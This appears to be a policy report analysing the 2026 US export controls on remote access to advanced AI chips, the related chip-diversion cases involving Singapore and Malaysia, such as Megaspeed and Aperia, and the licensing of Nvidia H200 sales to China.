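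A manufacturer also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign product. The de minimis provision of American export law normally exempts a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up only a small share of it. Companies that re-export or transfer advanced chips inside other equipment cannot rely on this provision if they have reason to know that someone will use the equipment in a way the rule restricts.

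### What suppliers have to find out

The requirement depends on the supplier's "knowledge", which in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. The supplier must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers and be able to produce it for BIS. Those checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

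Holland & Knight notes that BIS seems to read "ultimate parent" more broadly than ownership alone, because it includes control. A Singapore company with mostly Singaporean shareholders might count as Chinese if a minority investor in Shanghai could appoint its board. A supplier would not learn this from the company's address or share register, and the data centre might not know it either.

Law firms differ on whether a supplier counts as knowing of a violation when a data centre refuses to answer. Katten and WilmerHale say it does. National Law Review calls the refusal a red flag that the supplier has to resolve before going ahead, which implies that other evidence could resolve it. The difference may not matter much in practice, since a supplier has few other ways of learning who a data centre's customers are.

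Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers and operators a right to the information they now need. For instance, an operator that sells capacity wholesale to a cloud company may have no right to ask who that company rents it to.

When no licence is necessary, suppliers must still tell the recipient that it will need BIS's authorisation if it later starts supplying restricted-country companies above the limit. The recipient cannot then plausibly claim that it thought the American rules stopped applying on delivery.

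### From 500 chips to 900

For example, an operator in Japan might have two linked sites, each with 2,000 H100s. When the rule takes effect, the operator's Chinese-owned customers rent 500 chips at the first site. In January 2027 they ask for another 400 at the second.

First site: 500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000 TPP

Second site: 400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP

Together: 900 × 15,832 = 14,248,800 TPP

Each site is well below 12,000,000 TPP, but the threshold applies to their combined TPP because the sites are linked. The operator can rent out 257 of the extra chips, bringing the total to 757 chips, but needs a licence before it supplies any more.

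If the operator buys new chips for the expansion, its supplier has to consider the licence before shipping them. If it uses chips already in the racks, the operator itself has to apply, because BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, even though no hardware is sold or crosses a border. It makes no difference whether the operator imported the chips or has an American parent. The 90-day transition does not cover the operator either, because it was below the limit when the rule took effect.

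The operator could disconnect the sites, which would put each below the limit and leave customers with separate clusters of 500 and 400 chips. That might suit a company that runs finished models, but one that wanted all 900 chips for a single training run would lose the combined cluster it was paying for.

It is unclear how to count the 900 chips if they are divided among several customers. The preamble refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests a limit per company. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that companies within the rule's scope receive at a data centre, which suggests a combined total. If two unrelated Chinese companies had 450 chips each, each would have 7,124,400 TPP. The operator would not need a licence under a per-company limit, but would exceed a combined one. A careful operator would use the combined total until BIS says otherwise.

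Small data centres also have to watch what share of their computing power each customer uses. BIS maintains that the October 2023 clause already requires a licence to export chips on behalf of a restricted-country company, and that this includes a company remotely using more than half of a data centre's computing power. In the Japanese example, the share is 22.5% (900 of 4,000 chips). If a single Chinese-owned company rented 500 of the 800 chips in a smaller data centre, its share would be 62.5%, and a supplier that shipped the chips for this arrangement would need a licence even though the customer had only 7.9 million TPP.

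### The exception for recommender systems

An exporter does not need a remote-access licence if it reports the arrangement to BIS and the computing power goes only to a "commercial recommender system". Online retailers and social media companies use these systems to choose which products, posts or videos to show. The system must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, and the definition excludes anything that generates new content.

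A Chinese video app could therefore rank clips for its users on 5,000 H100s in Japan, more than six times the limit. If it also used some of those chips to write captions with a language model, it would lose the exception. BIS made the exception because it says recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security. That may be true of the software, but an H100 that ranks videos can also train a language model, and an initial report does not show what the chips do afterwards. The data centre would have to monitor its customer's workloads, or at least get a contractual right to inspect them.

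### Data centres that already had Chinese customers

If data centres were already supplying restricted-country companies with significant computing power before the rule came out and wish to continue, BIS requires them to obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". They must hold the licence by then, so an operator that applied in the last week would probably miss the deadline even if BIS had no objection to its customers.

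WilmerHale points out that BIS does not say which prohibition such a licence would lift. Suppose a Thai operator installed 2,000 H100s in 2025 and has rented 1,000 of them to the same Chinese company ever since. In February 2027 it is not importing anything and has not changed the use of its chips, so it is hard to see what regulated transaction would be taking place. BIS also did not define "significant" for this purpose, though it seems to have had the 12,000,000 TPP limit in mind.

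An operator that ignores the deadline may not have broken an identifiable rule, but it risks losing future access to American chips. For a business that has to replace its hardware every few years to stay competitive, that could be worse than a fine. BIS may expect this risk to make operators comply, given how it worded the threat.

### The licence for five countries

The second licence depends on where the chips go. Under an amendment to an older section of the export regulations, suppliers need permission to send advanced chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries, whatever their intended use. A supplier would need a licence to send a Brazilian hospital group a server for its own medical research, even if no one in China ever had access to it.

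BIS chose the five countries because it saw a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. Possible consequences include import restrictions, a worse status in the American export control system, and sanctions on the companies involved. A host state that does nothing about illicit rentals might therefore face trade measures unrelated to chips.

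The five are additions to an older list. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also restored the earlier licence requirements for countries in three restrictive groups. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced those requirements with a worldwide one.

The exemption for American-owned recipients requires monthly reports to BIS with details of the products. Katten says the American recipient must report, but WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster say the duty falls on the party that supplies or transfers the chips. The exemption may also be at risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the president recently commented on possible restrictions on data centres that American companies run abroad, though it is unclear whether these will become policy.

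Holland & Knight reports that advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities. For the five countries, by contrast, a company can work out for itself whether it is exempt, because that depends on where it or its ultimate parent is based. American ownership would exempt a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, but it does not seem to be enough to exempt one in Abu Dhabi.

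Neither exemption covers the remote-access licence, so even an approved data centre in Abu Dhabi needs one to supply a Chinese company above the limit.

### Two firms in one Singapore building

Suppose two cloud companies rent neighbouring halls in the same Singapore data centre. One is a subsidiary of a Texas company, and the other belongs to a family in Singapore. They share guards, power and network connections, and order the same servers from the same Taiwanese manufacturer.

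| Transaction | American-owned firm | Local firm |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 1,000 H100s for Singaporean customers | No licence, if the manufacturer reports monthly | Destination licence |
| Buys 1,000 H100s and will rent 900 to a Chinese-owned company | Remote-access licence | Both licences |
| Takes over 200 installed H100s from the other firm | No licence, if the local firm reports monthly | Destination licence |

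In the last row, the local firm would need American permission to receive the chips even if they moved only a few metres, from one hall to the next, because the rule covers transfers within Singapore as well as shipments to it.

The two firms present the same risk of theft from the building. BIS presumably trusts the American-owned firm more because its parent is within reach of American courts and has a large business at home to lose. Those are reasonable grounds for trust, but they don't show how well either firm checks its customers. Even with excellent controls, the local firm would have to wait for a licence while the American-owned firm took delivery.

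The difference also affects who can sell computing power in Singapore. While the local firm waits for its licence, it could rent chips from the American-owned firm and resell the capacity, since renting does not move any hardware. But the exemption covers American-headquartered recipients and end users, and if the American-owned firm bought the chips solely for the local firm, BIS might regard the local firm as the real end user. BIS already takes a similar view of Chinese companies that use most of a data centre remotely.

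### Chips that other companies design

BIS also tightened its rules for the factories that make and package chips, because controls on buying and renting American-designed chips would achieve less if a Chinese company could have its own advanced chips made abroad.

These factories must presume that certain advanced chips need a licence, unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized" or they can overcome the presumption in another way. The new rule gives them fewer ways to overcome it. A designer can become "authorized" only if its headquarters are in Taiwan or in one of two groups of favoured countries. Holland & Knight singles out Israel as one of the places affected, and expects immediate disruption for designers there that do not already have approved status. BIS wanted to see more of what companies from certain countries have made in third countries, but its headquarters test also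 covers designers in Israel, a close American ally.

### Whether BIS had the power

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues its rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to another BIS rule from the same month, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the Act allows the agency to regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items under American jurisdiction, and to restrict controlled items for end uses that threaten national security. The agency can also take other action necessary to carry out the Act, as long as no other law prohibits it.

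Renting out computing power does not obviously fit any of these descriptions. BIS had earlier advised cloud providers on the basis that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale), and the cloud industry widely relied on this advice.

The government mainly argues that the new control is a "logical extension" of the existing ones. Chinese companies already needed a licence to receive advanced chips, even at subsidiaries abroad, and remote access gives them much of what they would gain by owning the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around restrictions on physical shipments. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026)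 describes the rule as treating remote access as a form of diversion.

This shows why BIS would want the power, but the government also needs a legal basis for it. The drafters provided one by attaching the licence to the hardware. Formally, BIS licenses the export of a chip that the exporter knows will go to a particular use, rather than the rental, and then treats a later change of use as another transfer.

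The argument is fairly strong for new shipments. A supplier that sends 1,000 H100s to Malaysia is exporting a controlled item, and BIS has long been able to make an export licence depend on how the buyer will use the item. The argument is much weaker for chips that are already installed. A Malaysian company that lawfully bought its servers in 2024 and takes on a Chinese customer in 2027 ships nothing. To call this a transfer, BIS has to treat the customer's remote use as a new use of the chips, although the same company still owns them and uses them to sell computing power.

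The history of the Remote Access Security Act adds to the doubt. The bill would expand the 2018 statute to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' cloud access to technologies such as AI chips. BIS had advocated for it, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law by 18 November 2026, and it would have to start again if it did not pass before that Congress ended in January. BIS then did by regulation at least part of what it had asked Congress to authorise.

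That does not prove that BIS lacked the power. Agencies sometimes ask for legislation to settle a doubt or to gain wider authority, and a bill on cloud access in general would go further than a rule limited to advanced chips above a threshold. Still, a company challenging the rule could cite both the earlier advice and the campaign for the bill as evidence of how BIS had understood the statute.

BIS's account of the October 2023 clause has drawn sharper criticism. The new preamble says that the clause always covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company that used most of a data centre remotely, not only chips delivered to Chinese companies. It advises companies that broke this requirement to submit a voluntary self-disclosure. National Law Review objects that this makes the prohibition retroactive, and says that many companies in China and Southeast Asia will be surprised to learn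 of it. The rule they had read did not mention remote use, and official advice said that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations.

BIS could answer that the advice concerned cloud services in general, whereas a data centre filled with chips for one Chinese customer is closer to a purchase on that customer's behalf. That argument is plausible if the Chinese company paid for the hardware, but less convincing if an operator bought the chips for the open market and a single tenant later rented 51% of them.

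The government seems to have been divided over the rule. According to the press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it at all. BIS now has to defend and apply a reading of the law that departs from its earlier advice.

If Congress or a court narrowed the rule, the licence for the five countries would be the part most likely to survive, because it is an ordinary control on chip shipments. The local firm in Singapore would still need permission to buy its servers, while an operator in Japan could perhaps rent its existing servers to anyone.

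## How chips and computing reach restricted users through Singapore and Malaysia

Prosecutors and journalists describe two ways Chinese companies gain access to restricted chips through Singapore and Malaysia, two of the countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Either someone ships the hardware on to China, or it stays in a local data centre and the Chinese company rents it. Before November 2026, the American government prosecuted people for shipping the hardware to China but mostly tolerated the rentals.

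### Shipping, billing and renting

Suppose a Singapore company buys 1,000 H100s and tells the supplier that it will use them itself. If it sends them to a customer in China without an American re-export licence, it breaks American law. Singapore does not enforce that requirement, but the company may have committed fraud there by lying to its supplier. Since July 2025, sending the chips through Malaysia has also required a Malaysian permit.

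A company might pay in Singapore and have the supplier deliver the chips straight to Johor, the Malaysian state next door. The supplier's accounts may show a sale to Singapore, although the chips never went there. The arrangement is lawful if the delivery is lawful and nobody has lied about it, because export licences depend on where the hardware goes and who uses it, not on who gets the invoice.

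The company could also keep the chips in Johor and rent them to a Chinese customer. Shilov's *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country* relays a 2025 report that four people flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data. Their employer had rented 300 servers in Malaysia, containing at most 2,400 chips. If they were H100s, 2,400 chips would total about 38 million TPP, more than three times the present American limit. That limit did not exist then, and the rental broke no Malaysian law.

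The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes rentals to Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance as legal until November 2026, but BIS now says its October 2023 clause already covered some of them.

| Activity | American law | Singapore | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping advanced chips on to China | Licence required since October 2022 | Does not enforce the American licence, but false statements can be fraud | Own permit required since July 2025 |
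| Paying in Singapore for chips delivered elsewhere | Lawful if the delivery is | Lawful if the statements are true | No permit needed to import AI chips |
| Renting computing to a Chinese company | Licence required above 12,000,000 TPP since November 2026 | Does not enforce the American limit | No ban, but since November 2026 operators have had instructions not to serve seven firms |

According to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were in use there. Billing explains most of this gap, which American critics often cite against Singapore. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the vast majority of advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore go directly to their final destinations without entering the country.

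About one chip in 22 billed to Singapore stays there if the 1% is a share of Nvidia's worldwide sales, or one in 100 if it is a share of the chips billed to Singapore. Neither figure measures smuggling, because a chip that a multinational pays for through its Singapore office and installs in Japan adds as much to the gap between billing and delivery as one that ends up illegally in Shanghai. The gap does mean that Singapore's customs officers never see most of the chips billed to the country.

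### The server fraud cases

Singapore's main criminal case began with raids on 26 February 2025. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day. In the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the minister said an anonymous tip-off, not a foreign government, had started the investigation. The American suppliers Dell and Super Micro had sold servers to companies in Singapore, which had sent them to Malaysia. The minister did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination and had asked Malaysia and the United States for information.

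The case has since grown. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), prosecutors allege that officers of three companies in the Aperia Group conspired to deceive Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 by telling them that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The controller of a fourth company, Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Super Micro that his firm would hold the servers and lease them out. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison for an individual. Police also barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, which they say one of the accused bought partly with criminal proceeds.

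Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that in November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against an executive of two other companies, which had bought 917 servers from Aperia. Prosecutors allege that the companies had reason to believe the servers were linked to Aperia's crimes. A court has yet to decide whether anyone lied.

The case shows how Singapore can act against circumvention without enforcing American law. Suppliers ask who will use a server largely because American rules make them answerable for it. By prosecuting false answers, Singapore protects the information the American licence depends on. But if a buyer openly told its supplier that the servers were going to China, and the supplier sold them anyway, Singapore would have no false statement to prosecute, even though both companies might have broken American law.

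### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is under investigation in both countries, but neither has announced charges against it. Company records cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* show that it began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. It was an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm.

The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal* reports that the company's assets rose from $32.9 million in 2023 to $2.98 billion in 2024. Its liabilities rose to almost the same amount, so nearly all the money came from lenders, customers or other creditors. Bloomberg calculated that the company's affiliates had imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025 and called it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-east Asia.

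Purchases on that scale were lawful in themselves. They would have needed an American licence if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, if the chips were really going to China or, as BIS now reads the 2023 clause, if Megaspeed bought them on behalf of a Chinese company.

The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 after its monitoring systems flagged suspicious activity, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations by several companies. In May the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the firm.

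On 24 June 2025, BIS agents and Singapore officers carried out a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed, a check on whether delivered goods are where the buyer said they would be. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) reports that, according to Singapore's home affairs ministry, the ministry first learned of the American interest in the company then. The two governments had been investigating Megaspeed separately for four months. Singapore police interviewed Alice Huang, then the company's chief executive, on the day of the check and impounded her passport. The US Justice Department later took the lead in the American investigation. Megaspeed has not said what the agents examined or whether they found violations.

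The allegations became public in October 2025. *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* (Shilov) summarises a New York Times investigation alleging that Megaspeed spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips and made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. About a year after the Commerce Department opened its investigation, Senator Cotton's office (2025) sent the department a letter describing the case as diversion.

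In February 2026 Singapore's police and prosecutors concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information about her role, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. The company and six other people are still under investigation. The ministry blamed the lack of evidence on how little information it had received from the United States and other countries, so the decision is weak evidence about where the chips went.

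Indonesian police also searched the office of a Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026, at the FBI's request. An unnamed Indonesian official told *The Straits Times* that officers found server racks that looked unused, and no graphics processors (The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026)). The official claimed that most of Megaspeed's hardware had probably gone to Indonesia and that investigators believed much of it had continued to China. This is the most specific official account of onward shipment, but it comes from one anonymous source. It also seems to conflict with the Malaysian prime minister's statement that there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left Malaysia, where Singapore says the servers went.

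### The blacklisting

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related firms to its Entity List on 23 November 2026, though some Asian reports give the 24th. Companies on the list can receive items under American export control only with a licence. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security will review licence applications for these seven firms under a presumption of denial. The government based the listing on a significant risk of diversion, which is a much lower standard than proof that diversion took place.

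The timing had a lot to do with politics. Megaspeed had become front-page news because of its former chief executive's links to Nvidia's leadership, and on 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that the Commerce Department had still not listed the company. President Trump defended the commerce secretary, who he said might have delayed the listing to avoid a "blowup" with China. If that is right, Megaspeed remained free to receive many controlled goods partly because of US relations with China, whatever investigators thought of the evidence.

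People who follow export controls disagree about how much the Megaspeed listing adds. The most advanced chips already fall under American law wherever they are made, and for those the listing turns a case-by-case review into a probable refusal. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports an objection from Chris McGuire, a former White House official. He argues that the listing has essentially no effect on chips made in Taiwan because BIS left out the Footnote 4 designation, which would have extended the listing to more foreign-made goods. His objection has more force for weaker chips that American law would reach only through Footnote 4.

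One of the seven firms is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. According to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, a person familiar with the deal said Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about US$4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in South-east Asia, and had taken some of their assets as security. The person said such prepayments were common in the industry.

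Reuters later obtained internal Megaspeed records of deals worth US$13.3 billion, which Business Today summarised in *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*. They include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computing systems and an order worth $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Both work out at about $3.45 million per system, so the deposit may have covered roughly the whole price of the hardware. If a Chinese company's subsidiary paid for the machines before anyone installed them, the arrangement starts to look like a purchase on its behalf, which could matter legally. But the records do not show who used the computing, whether Chinese firms had remote access, or that anyone shipped hardware to China.

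Alibaba has promised to challenge the listing of Apex, which it calls erroneous, and says that Apex never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed denies the allegations and says that its business is lawful, that it cooperated with the American inspections, and that it has hired a US law firm to count its chips and verify its compliance. The count could resolve much of the dispute over Megaspeed if the law firm publishes it, because it should show whether the billions of dollars' worth of chips are still in their racks.

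### Estimating the amounts

Prosecutions give amounts for particular deals, but not for those the authorities missed. The first three defendants in the Singapore case faced charges involving about US$390 million, according to CNA's *More investigations needed for 3 men accused of fraud*. The 917 servers in the later charges would hold about 7,300 chips if each had eight. American prosecutors have charged larger schemes. In March 2026 they accused three people linked to Super Micro, including a co-founder, of helping to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China through South-east Asia and Taiwan, according to iTnews' *Singapore says US offered limited help in its probe*. The Commerce and Justice departments count 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

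These amounts cannot be added together. The Singapore figures are the value of allegedly dishonest purchases, wherever the servers ended up, and the same servers may appear in an American case. Megaspeed's US$4.6 billion is the value of its imports, which the company says it still uses lawfully. The US$13.3 billion in its records includes orders, deposits and loans, so it may count some machines twice and include others that never arrived. The alleged smuggling therefore ranges from hundreds of millions of dollars in one case to several billion across the American cases, with no reliable upper limit.

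The evidence on rented computing is weaker still. Several industry and government sources told *The Straits Times* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leases about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor (The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026)). A source familiar with DayOne, a large operator there, said TikTok accounted for less than 40% of the company's bookings and used ordinary processors rather than AI chips. Both statements could be true, since DayOne is only one operator. But if much of ByteDance's capacity runs on ordinary processors, the 90% figure overstates its share of Johor's AI computing. The capacity on ordinary processors would also fall outside the American rule, which counts only advanced chips.

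### How Singapore and Malaysia responded

Singapore's position has three parts, which are less consistent than its ministers suggest. It does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it expects companies to take them into account and acts against firms that fraudulently use Singapore to evade them. In November 2026, Wong offered to help the United States check chips in Singapore, and said the government knew exactly how data centres there were using them. The offer covers only the small share of chips that enter the country, and Singapore depends on other governments for the rest.

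The United States wants Singapore to police a supply chain that begins with American firms, but Singapore says it cannot get the records it needs from one of them, Super Micro. Singapore's home affairs ministry says the company gave police only limited cooperation. Washington has given little help. The police have repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI to intervene since September 2025, but the ministry says it has still received limited information about the company. On 17 November, officials from the two countries agreed to work on practical arrangements for trusted access to American technology.

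Malaysia has gone further: since July 2025, its Strategic Trade Act has required companies to get a permit to export, re-export, tranship or move high-performance American AI chips through the country. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* says this effectively makes Malaysia an extension of US export controls. The permit does not replace the American licence, so a Malaysian company moving 100 H100s from Johor to its own data centre in Thailand now needs a Malaysian permit for the export and an American licence for the re-export.

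The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* reports that importing AI chips into Malaysia requires no permit, so Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, could bring in its own servers and install them in rented data centres. Malaysian officials visited those sites, but the trade ministry later denied that the visits amounted to clearance and described them as routine monitoring. The ministry is now checking with customs whether any chips were re-exported, and has announced no finding of wrongdoing.

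After the blacklisting, the ministry had data centre operators instructed not to host the seven firms, lease them space or provide them with services. This seems to reach further than the American listing itself, because an Entity List licence governs the supply of goods, software and technology. The Malaysian instruction also covers, for example, a landlord who would rent Speedmatrix an empty hall without supplying any chips. Malaysia, like Singapore, says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls. But in this case it accepted an American decision as sufficient reason to exclude companies from its market, which comes close to unilateral recognition of a blacklist. It did so even though it disputes part of the list. The United States described three of the firms as Malaysian, while Malaysia says only two are.

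Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators not to do business in the country if they were unwilling to follow American rules. Malaysia had already accepted export-control obligations in its 2025 trade agreement with Washington, and it has a large industry to protect. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* cites the researcher Maria Monica Wihardja, who notes that neighbouring Thailand has not fully implemented its export control framework and that Indonesia has no dedicated regime. Tighter checks in Singapore and Malaysia could therefore push some of the trade towards those two countries.

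### The cost to the host states

Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit. Much of this investment depends on customers who may now need an American licence. By June, Malaysia had signed agreements to supply data centres with 8.4 gigawatts of power, only about 30% of which is linked to US-headquartered companies, according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*. It is unclear who will use the other 5.9 gigawatts. Some of the users will be Chinese companies, but others could be Malaysian banks or Australian cloud providers.

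The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that, in the worst case, Malaysia's growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. This case assumes that data centre operations are disrupted for six months and that developers postpone 25% of the capacity under construction. Malaysia's economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026, so this loss would be noticeable but not severe. The effect is probably small relative to the investment because much of the money is spent on imported servers, which add little to Malaysian output.

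The outcome could be worse than CIMB's worst case. The American rule has no end date, so BIS could take longer than six months to decide who gets licences, or refuse them to a whole class of customers. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project, speaking anonymously, thought that up to half of the planned capacity signed for in South-east Asia might never be built. Much of that capacity was always doubtful, because operators had reserved more electricity than they could be sure of using to lock in the price.

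Lenders have already reacted. A banker in Kuala Lumpur said his institution had put new data centre deals on hold and expected three to six months of uncertainty. DayOne and the Australian firm Firmus Grid have shelved plans to go public, and AirTrunk has postponed raising US$1.5 billion through a Singapore property trust. The rule may not explain all of this, because some Malaysian deals had stalled before BIS published it.

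Singapore has less to lose, since few of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore arrive there and American companies already rent much of its data centre space. Wong thought the country could manage the loss of transhipment trade and worried more about chips for local users. Digital Realty, an American operator with 50 megawatts to fill in a new Singapore building, said it might prefer tenants who can import chips more easily under the new rules. A Singaporean cloud company could therefore lose space there before BIS had looked at its application.

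## Nvidia H200 chips between American export licences and Chinese import policy

From January 2026, Chinese companies could not only rent Nvidia's advanced chips in South-east Asia but also had a realistic chance of buying H200s for their own data centres in China. Each sale needed an export licence from Washington and Beijing's permission to import the chips. By November, Washington had cleared ten buyers, but Beijing had admitted only some of the chips, and about 600,000 were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong.

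### What the American rule changed

The United States barred H200 exports to China until President Trump said in December 2025 that approved customers could buy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications that meet a list of conditions, though the bureau can still deny those applications.

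The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at 15,840 TPP, qualifies, and so does AMD's MI325X. Memory bandwidth, which TPP leaves out, is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. It matters for running a language model because the chip must read the model's parameters repeatedly as it produces text. An eligible chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia could not design a new product to fit just under both limits.

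Only exports from the United States get the easier review. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a direct shipment from there to Shanghai would still face a presumption of denial. The chips therefore have to pass through the United States, which collects a 25% tariff on them, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

Before the chips leave the United States again, an independent laboratory must confirm that their processing performance, memory and connections to other chips do not exceed what the exporter declared. It may test a sample from each shipment. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial interest in the sale.

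The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need. It must describe how the buyer will screen remote users to keep out military and intelligence users and blacklisted companies. If the buyer rents out computing power, BIS wants a list of intended remote customers from China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus and Venezuela. BIS says it will routinely check what exporters certify, but it would probably need Chinese cooperation to inspect a data centre in Hangzhou.

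One licence condition bars a buyer that rents out computing power from transferring the weights of models trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba has a large cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models. Read literally, the condition would stop Alibaba from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s, because it contains no exception for open release.

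### Half of American sales

Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received for use at home. BIS measures both amounts in aggregate TPP and counts American deliveries from the product's first commercial shipment up to the licence application. Suppose Nvidia has delivered 800,000 H200s to American customers:

800,000 × 15,840 = 12.672 billion TPP

Half of that: 6.336 billion TPP

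6.336 billion ÷ 15,840 = 400,000 chips

The rule compares H200 exports to China with H200 deliveries in the United States, so the TPP cancels out and Nvidia can export one chip for every two it has delivered domestically. If it has delivered 800,000 domestically and exported 300,000, it can export another 100,000. To export another 150,000 instead, it would first have to deliver 100,000 more in the United States.

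A cumulative count gives a higher limit to an older chip with years of American sales. But the limit stops growing when American customers move on to a newer one. Nvidia had already focused its production on the newer Blackwell line by December 2025, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

The limit is still generous. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the ten approved buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Lenovo, could buy up to 75,000 chips each. Nvidia could have supplied all 750,000 chips once it had delivered 1.5 million H200s to American customers.

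### Easier in Shenzhen than in Johor

Chinese-headquartered companies face a stricter US licensing policy for H200s abroad than in China, because the January rule kept the old policy for their operations outside the country. If a Shenzhen cloud company wants 1,000 H200s for a data centre in Shenzhen, BIS reviews the application case by case, but if it wants them for its own data centre in Johor, BIS applies a presumption of denial.

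Since November 2026 the company has had a better chance of using the chips in Johor by renting them than by owning them. A Malaysian operator could buy the 1,000 chips and rent them to the company. This arrangement also needs American licences, but BIS reviews the applications case by case.

This order of preference is odd for a government worried about misuse. Singapore and Malaysia both give American officials some help against diversion, whereas the Chinese state can get at chips in Shenzhen, where American inspectors have little access. BIS may have wanted to keep sales to Chinese companies inside the volume limit, which counts only exports to China and Macau, but it could have done that by also counting exports to those companies' foreign sites.

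The policy gives a Chinese company that wants to own H200s a reason to install them at home. It also lets Beijing decide whether the sale goes ahead, because Beijing controls imports into China but not into Malaysia. When Beijing does not let the chips in, the company's remaining lawful option is to rent chips abroad, which the American rule of November 2026 was meant to restrict.

### What Beijing let in

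China had already refused the weaker H20 after Washington cleared it in 2025. Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s when Beijing, citing security concerns, told companies to stop buying them, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

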